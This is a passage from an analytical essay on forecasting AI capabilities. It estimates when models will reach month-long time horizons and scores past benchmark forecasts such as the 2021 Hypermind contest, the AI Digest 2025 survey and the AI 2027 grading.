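They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which stays close to the earlier trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, a 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the required growth falls in the slow period.

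The forecast therefore depends heavily on when the slowdown starts. Horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. If a model's horizon starts at 35 hours and doubles every five months, it reaches 167 hours in October 2027, before the projected slowdown. With a fourfold transfer gap, models on the same trend would be able to do a month of real work in August 2028. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, that date would slip to April 2029.

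The strict link between compute and horizons is also questionable. Anything else that grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, such as the number of AI researchers, would fit the historical data just as well. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research and speed up progress without more compute. They acknowledge that their forecast would fail if such a loop began.

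### METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic

The main evidence for such a loop is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The finding rests partly on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If METR is right, Whitfill and colleagues' equation has already failed at Anthropic.

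METR is much less sure that AI's help accounts for 80% of the acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that Claude mostly assists researchers rather than working alone. In informal polls on Slack, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't mean the whole company speeds up as much.

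Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect of coding agents on researchers' output from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled that output. The result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

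Outsiders can't check most of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could show others how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but without it, a forecaster should treat METR's conclusion as expert testimony rather than a measurement.

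The public part is consistent with a smaller effect. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but his reason, according to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, is that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability.

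Ord's objection matters for forecasting because a one-off jump raises the current horizon but doesn't shorten the next doubling. A forecaster who includes Mythos's jump in the starting level and also assumes growth at 1.9 times the old rate would count the jump twice.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion; they were just the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR does say the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but it gives outsiders no way to estimate how large the jump was.

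For the month-long software task, 1.4 is more relevant than 1.9 because the question concerns the best public model from any company. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, so its progress may overstate how quickly the frontier is moving. OpenAI's public models show little acceleration. Their ECI rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, compared with 14 or 15 for the frontier's recent trend. But OpenAI may have stronger models that it hasn't released, and METR's higher estimate includes unreleased models from Anthropic.

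Infobae reports METR's concern that growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more exceptional than it is. The index also covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate progress on real work.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Rodriguez reports that the company stated in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had crossed its threshold of two years' progress in one year, partly because of what it expected from its next models.

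### The AI Futures Project's November revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi.

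They responded with several new forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
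| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates will be too early. The February 2027 forecast is especially fragile because it comes from the small share of simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, in a model that had just failed to predict that estimate. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulated futures to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

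All the project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so anyone using the dates has to estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause.

### Completing the forecast

A change in trend is a serious possibility even without the dispute over Anthropic. Epoch AI tested several curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence that three had already accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. One clear break in about three and a half years suggests, very roughly, a 43% chance of another in the next two years. METR's findings and the calls for a slowdown justify a somewhat higher figure. The calculation below assumes a 45% chance that growth continues at the same rate, a 30% chance that it becomes 1.5 times as fast and a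 25% chance that it slows to half the rate. These weights are judgements, and readers can substitute their own.

The next table shows how many months after mid-November 2026 AI systems would reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours if the trend doesn't change.

| Doubling time | From 70 hours | From 35 hours | From 17.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4.5 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| 5 months | 6.3 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
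| 7 months | 8.8 | 15.8 | 22.8 |

Suppose the middle value of each input gets a weight of 40% and the outer values 30% each. The central cell then has a probability of 16%, the corners 9% and the other cells 12%. The end of 2027 is 13.5 months away, and six cells fall within that time, with a total probability of 67%. If growth becomes 1.5 times as fast, the total rises to 91%. If growth halves, it drops to 21%. Weighting the three cases gives

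0.45 × 67% + 0.30 × 91% + 0.25 × 21% ≈ 63%.

The same procedure works for the 80% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three to four hours in the spring, so 8 hours is a plausible starting level for November, with a range of 4 to 16 hours. For real work, the calculation uses the 50% horizon and transfer gaps of 1, 4 and 16, again weighted 30%, 40% and 30%.

| Chance that a model has the ability | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 |
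|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of 167 hours in tests | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 80% horizon of 167 hours in tests | 17% | 62% | 79% |
| 50% success on a month of real work | 26% | 62% | 82% |

To see which input matters most, a forecaster can vary one at a time and keep the others at their middle values.

| Input varied | Range | Months to 167 hours in tests | Months to a month of real work |
|---|---|---|---|
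| None | Middle values | 11 | 21 |
| Starting level | 70 to 17.5 hours | 6–16 | 16–26 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 to 7 months | 8–16 | 15–30 |
| Transfer gap | 1 to 16 | Not used | 11–31 |
| Change in trend | 1.5 times as fast to half as fast | 8–23 | 14–43 |

Both dates depend most on whether the growth trend lasts. The date for real work depends next on how well test results carry over to work, which can move it across a range of 20 months. Evidence on these two questions would help more than measuring today's best model more precisely.

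The transfer calculation also assumes that horizons at work grow as fast as horizons in tests, which Naam disputes. Suppose the gap is fourfold today, and the test horizon doubles every five months but the work horizon doubles every seven. AI systems would then take 30 months instead of 21 to reach a work horizon of one month, and by then the gap would be about thirteenfold.

The figures near 100% in the table of probabilities are too high. No combination of inputs includes a complete halt, such as one caused by a war or a ban. The calculation also treats the inputs as independent, but fast growth since February would imply a high starting level too. This link makes very early and very late dates more likely. A simple correction is to reserve a 10% chance for everything the calculation leaves out and count none of it as success. This lowers the end-of-2027 probability for the 50% version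 from 63% to 57%.

The forecast question also requires a measurement, and METR may still have too few very long tasks to measure a horizon of 167 hours. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that METR or a substitute can produce a valid result for a model released by the end of 2027, rising to 75% for 2028 and 80% for 2029. Multiplying the probability that a model has the capability by these figures gives the chance that the question resolves "yes" for a model released by each date.

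| Version of the question | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of at least 167 hours | 34% | 62% | 70% |
| 80% horizon of at least 167 hours | 9% | 42% | 57% |

The 50% version therefore passes even odds during 2028 and the 80% version during 2029. The superforecasters' answers about eight-hour tasks, extended earlier to 167 hours, gave a slightly later range for the 80% version, from late 2029 to early 2031. The 9% for the end of 2027 is also consistent with Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which described 80% reliability on month-long tasks as unlikely by the start of 2028, though it was written before the rapid progress of 2026. The 9% includes allowances for doubts about measurement and for events outside the model. Without them, it would be 17%.

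## Scoring past capability forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives a 34% chance that a public model will have a measured 50% horizon of 167 hours by the end of 2027. If it happens, that won't make the forecast wrong, because events with a 34% chance should happen about a third of the time. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

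### Calibration and two scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. About seven of ten events forecast at 70% should happen. For forecasts of quantities, such as benchmark scores, about eight of ten results should fall inside the forecaster's 80% intervals.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If half of all questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone. Someone who answers either 90% or 10%, and favors the correct outcome nine times in ten, is equally well calibrated and far more useful.

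The Brier score separates the two. It is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 34% scores 0.44 if the event happens and 0.12 if it doesn't. Over many questions, a person who always answers 50% averages 0.25, and a person who answers 90% or 10% and is right 90% of the time averages 0.09.

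The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 34% forecast scores ln 0.34, or −1.08, after a "yes", and ln 0.66, or −0.42, after a "no". Scores closer to zero are better. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is −4.6. After a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier score is only slightly worse, but the logarithmic score falls to −6.9, and after a forecast of 0% it is minus infinity.

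Under both rules, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if they answer 70% and 0.30 if they answer 100%.

### Why there is so little to score

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten 80% intervals, there is about a one-in-eight chance that six or fewer will contain the actual result. Ten questions are therefore too few to distinguish good calibration from mild overconfidence, and many sets of resolved capability forecasts have fewer than ten.

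The outcomes are also correlated. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%, and the best on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 72%. A forecaster who hadn't expected o3 would have been wrong about both for the same reason. Questions with several deadlines have the same problem. The forecasts for the 50% version of the month-long task were 34%, 62% and 70% for the ends of 2027, 2028 and 2029. If a model first does this in June 2028, the Brier scores will be 0.12, 0.14 and 0.09, which would look like three good forecasts even though all three depend on the date of one event.

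Benchmarks can also change before the deadline. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the task suite two weeks after Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the later regularization fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut would lower a result of 26 hours to 21, below Cotra's 24-hour median. METR revised the suite again in November.

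### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had helped create, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The other two tested how well models recognize video and classify images altered to mislead them. Forecasters gave full probability distributions, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

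The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The paper that introduced the benchmark had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, so substantial progress would probably need new algorithms. The forecasters still predicted about 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the figure was so high and wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%.

A Google model scored 50.3% in 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

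| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Misleading images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

On MATH, the forecasters had expected the odds of solving a problem to double in a year, but the odds rose almost 14-fold. Both the MATH and MMLU results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasts missed even with wide margins of error.

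Part of the miss was bad luck, because Google released its result on the day the questions closed. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be. Lifland, who took part, thought a better interface might have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he didn't think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no restriction on the shape of the distribution. The 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

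One reader of Steinhardt's review suggested that the forecasters could have checked how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release. MATH was new and researchers had tried few models on it, so a low score was weak evidence that it would stay hard. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A forecaster who looked up such cases might still have chosen a low median for MATH, but would have given a jump in scores a much higher probability. *AI forecasting two years in* describes the forecasts that Steinhardt himself registered for the following years.

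The contest covered only four benchmarks. A Metaculus tournament with prize money gave a more mixed result. For each question, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* calculates the percentile of the forecast where the true value fell. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, and over the whole tournament they did. But the fuller version on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, shows that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the analysis.

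### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI's progress over the next year. Epoch AI analysed the answers together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 participants were recruited mostly through X and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave this a 50% chance by 2042.

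The first five rows below are benchmarks. RE-Bench scores machine-learning research on a scale where 1 matches a human expert's reference solution, Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and OSWorld tests simple computer use. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
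|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

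The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by chance. Participants who answered before o3's announcement had a median about 30 points too low, those who answered afterwards had one about 10 points too high, and the combined median was 40%. The second group seems to have overreacted to a single jump in the score. Part of that jump was an artefact, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI measured o3 at no more than about 19%.

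Forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low. Based on the reasons participants gave, Epoch AI thinks many judged the challenges hard without projecting the trend in scores forward. Others expected companies to avoid reporting results that would make their models look dangerous. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, but it may only have been too early, since Claude Opus 5 later scored 97%.

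Across the five benchmarks, the 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because the roughly 130 to 150 intervals for each benchmark all concern a single outcome. There were only five outcomes, and several of them depended on the same models.

The largest error was in the revenue forecasts, which were too low. The survey's starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's share of it came from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only part of the error. Participants overestimated public concern about technology, expecting it to rise to more than three times its eventual level.

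Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 and an average logarithmic score of −0.72, both slightly worse than answering 50% each time (0.25 and −0.69). These scores show very little about the forecasters' skill, because there were only three questions and all were settled by one company's judgement of its own models. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

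People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress over one year than other forecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. These results therefore give no reason to prefer either group's longer-term view.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* also made predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), by the same authors, concluded that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later put the figure closer to 75%. Developments that the scenario spread over two years would take just over three years at 65% of its pace, or two years and eight months at 75%.

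Forecasters who grade themselves choose which predictions to count and how to weight them. Here they found that they had been too aggressive, so self-flattery is a smaller worry. A larger one is that AI speeds up its own development in *AI 2027*, so a pace measured in 2025 may not hold for later years. After METR's report on Anthropic, Zvi judged AI's acceleration of research to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam looked at tasks inside AI companies and calculates that the scenario overstates the length of task that agents can handle by more than a hundredfold. This doesn't clearly count as a failed forecast, because the scenario gave its task lengths on METR's scale and the forecasters knew that real work could be much harder.

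### Forecasts for 2026

Few capability questions have resolved for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. One was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median forecast was 14%, but the best result on one of the benchmark's problem sets was 33%, more than twice as high. This is a large miss, though its size could differ on another set.

The panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 also looks too low, because METR had already measured 3.1 hours in May. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that METR's November update shows GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take people about a working week. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as was typical in METR's first study, Astra's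 80% horizon would be about eight hours.

Cotra's January 2026 forecasts appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Besides the 24-hour horizon, she predicted that the top ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile: 15 to 40) | About 40 hours, if Faisal's account is right |
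| Top ECI score | 169 | 167 in September; 174 on Globaia's undated dashboard |

Both forecasts will probably turn out too low. A 40-hour horizon would be at Cotra's 80th percentile, so a miss of that size would be unremarkable. The ECI forecast is closer. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate. At either rate, the frontier would rise from 167 in early September to about 172 by the end of December, three points above the forecast. The two errors shouldn't count as independent evidence, because time horizons and the ECI rise together.

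By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra now guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if METR could measure it. If the result is 40 hours, her revised forecast will be further off than her original one, and she will have overreacted much as the survey participants did to o3. But Astra came out in September, and a stronger model could still exceed 100 hours by December.

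January's list also included ten practical tasks. Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would be able to do each of the first five, such as organising a birthday party for 20 children, by the end of the year. She was equally confident that it would still be unable to do each of the other five, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests, so she expected one mistake in each group. Tasks like these are harder to score than benchmarks, but they cover abilities that benchmarks leave out.

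### Do forecasters usually underestimate AI?

Forecasts of benchmark performance have underestimated progress more often than not. The clearest recent case is a forecast of the time horizon of models working without writing out their reasoning, meaning the length of task they can do. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this horizon would pass seven minutes by 2028. A few months later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks were nearly too easy to measure it, but even the bottom of the paper's wider range, eight minutes, was above the forecast for 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a similar error. Its author had expected horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, and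 now estimates 20 times.

These last two examples make the pattern look stronger than it is, because people are more likely to write about a forecast that was badly wrong than one that came close. The AI Digest survey is better evidence, since its organisers fixed the questions in advance and published every result. Of its five median benchmark forecasts, two were clearly too low, two were nearly exact and one was too high. Cotra, who finished third, overestimated progress on almost every benchmark that year and probably underestimated progress the next year. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred. So forecasters don't always underestimate progress, and this bias seems weaker among people who already expected progress to be rapid.

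Forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks have erred in both directions. Forecasters overestimated public concern and publications but underestimated revenue. The first two errors fit the view that AI does better on tests than in the world, while the third contradicts it. Participants in the AI Digest survey were unusually optimistic about AI, yet they predicted only about half of the actual revenue. Revenue doesn't measure how much work AI completes, though, and almost nobody registered forecasts of that. OpenAI now publishes success rates on delegated research tasks. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35% this year, and forecasters could predict next October's figure. A few years of such forecasts would test the gap between benchmarks and work much better than the present record can.

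The growth rates and starting level in the forecast for the month-long software task already include the 2026 gains that surprised other people, so none of this justifies moving its dates earlier. Doing so would count those gains twice.
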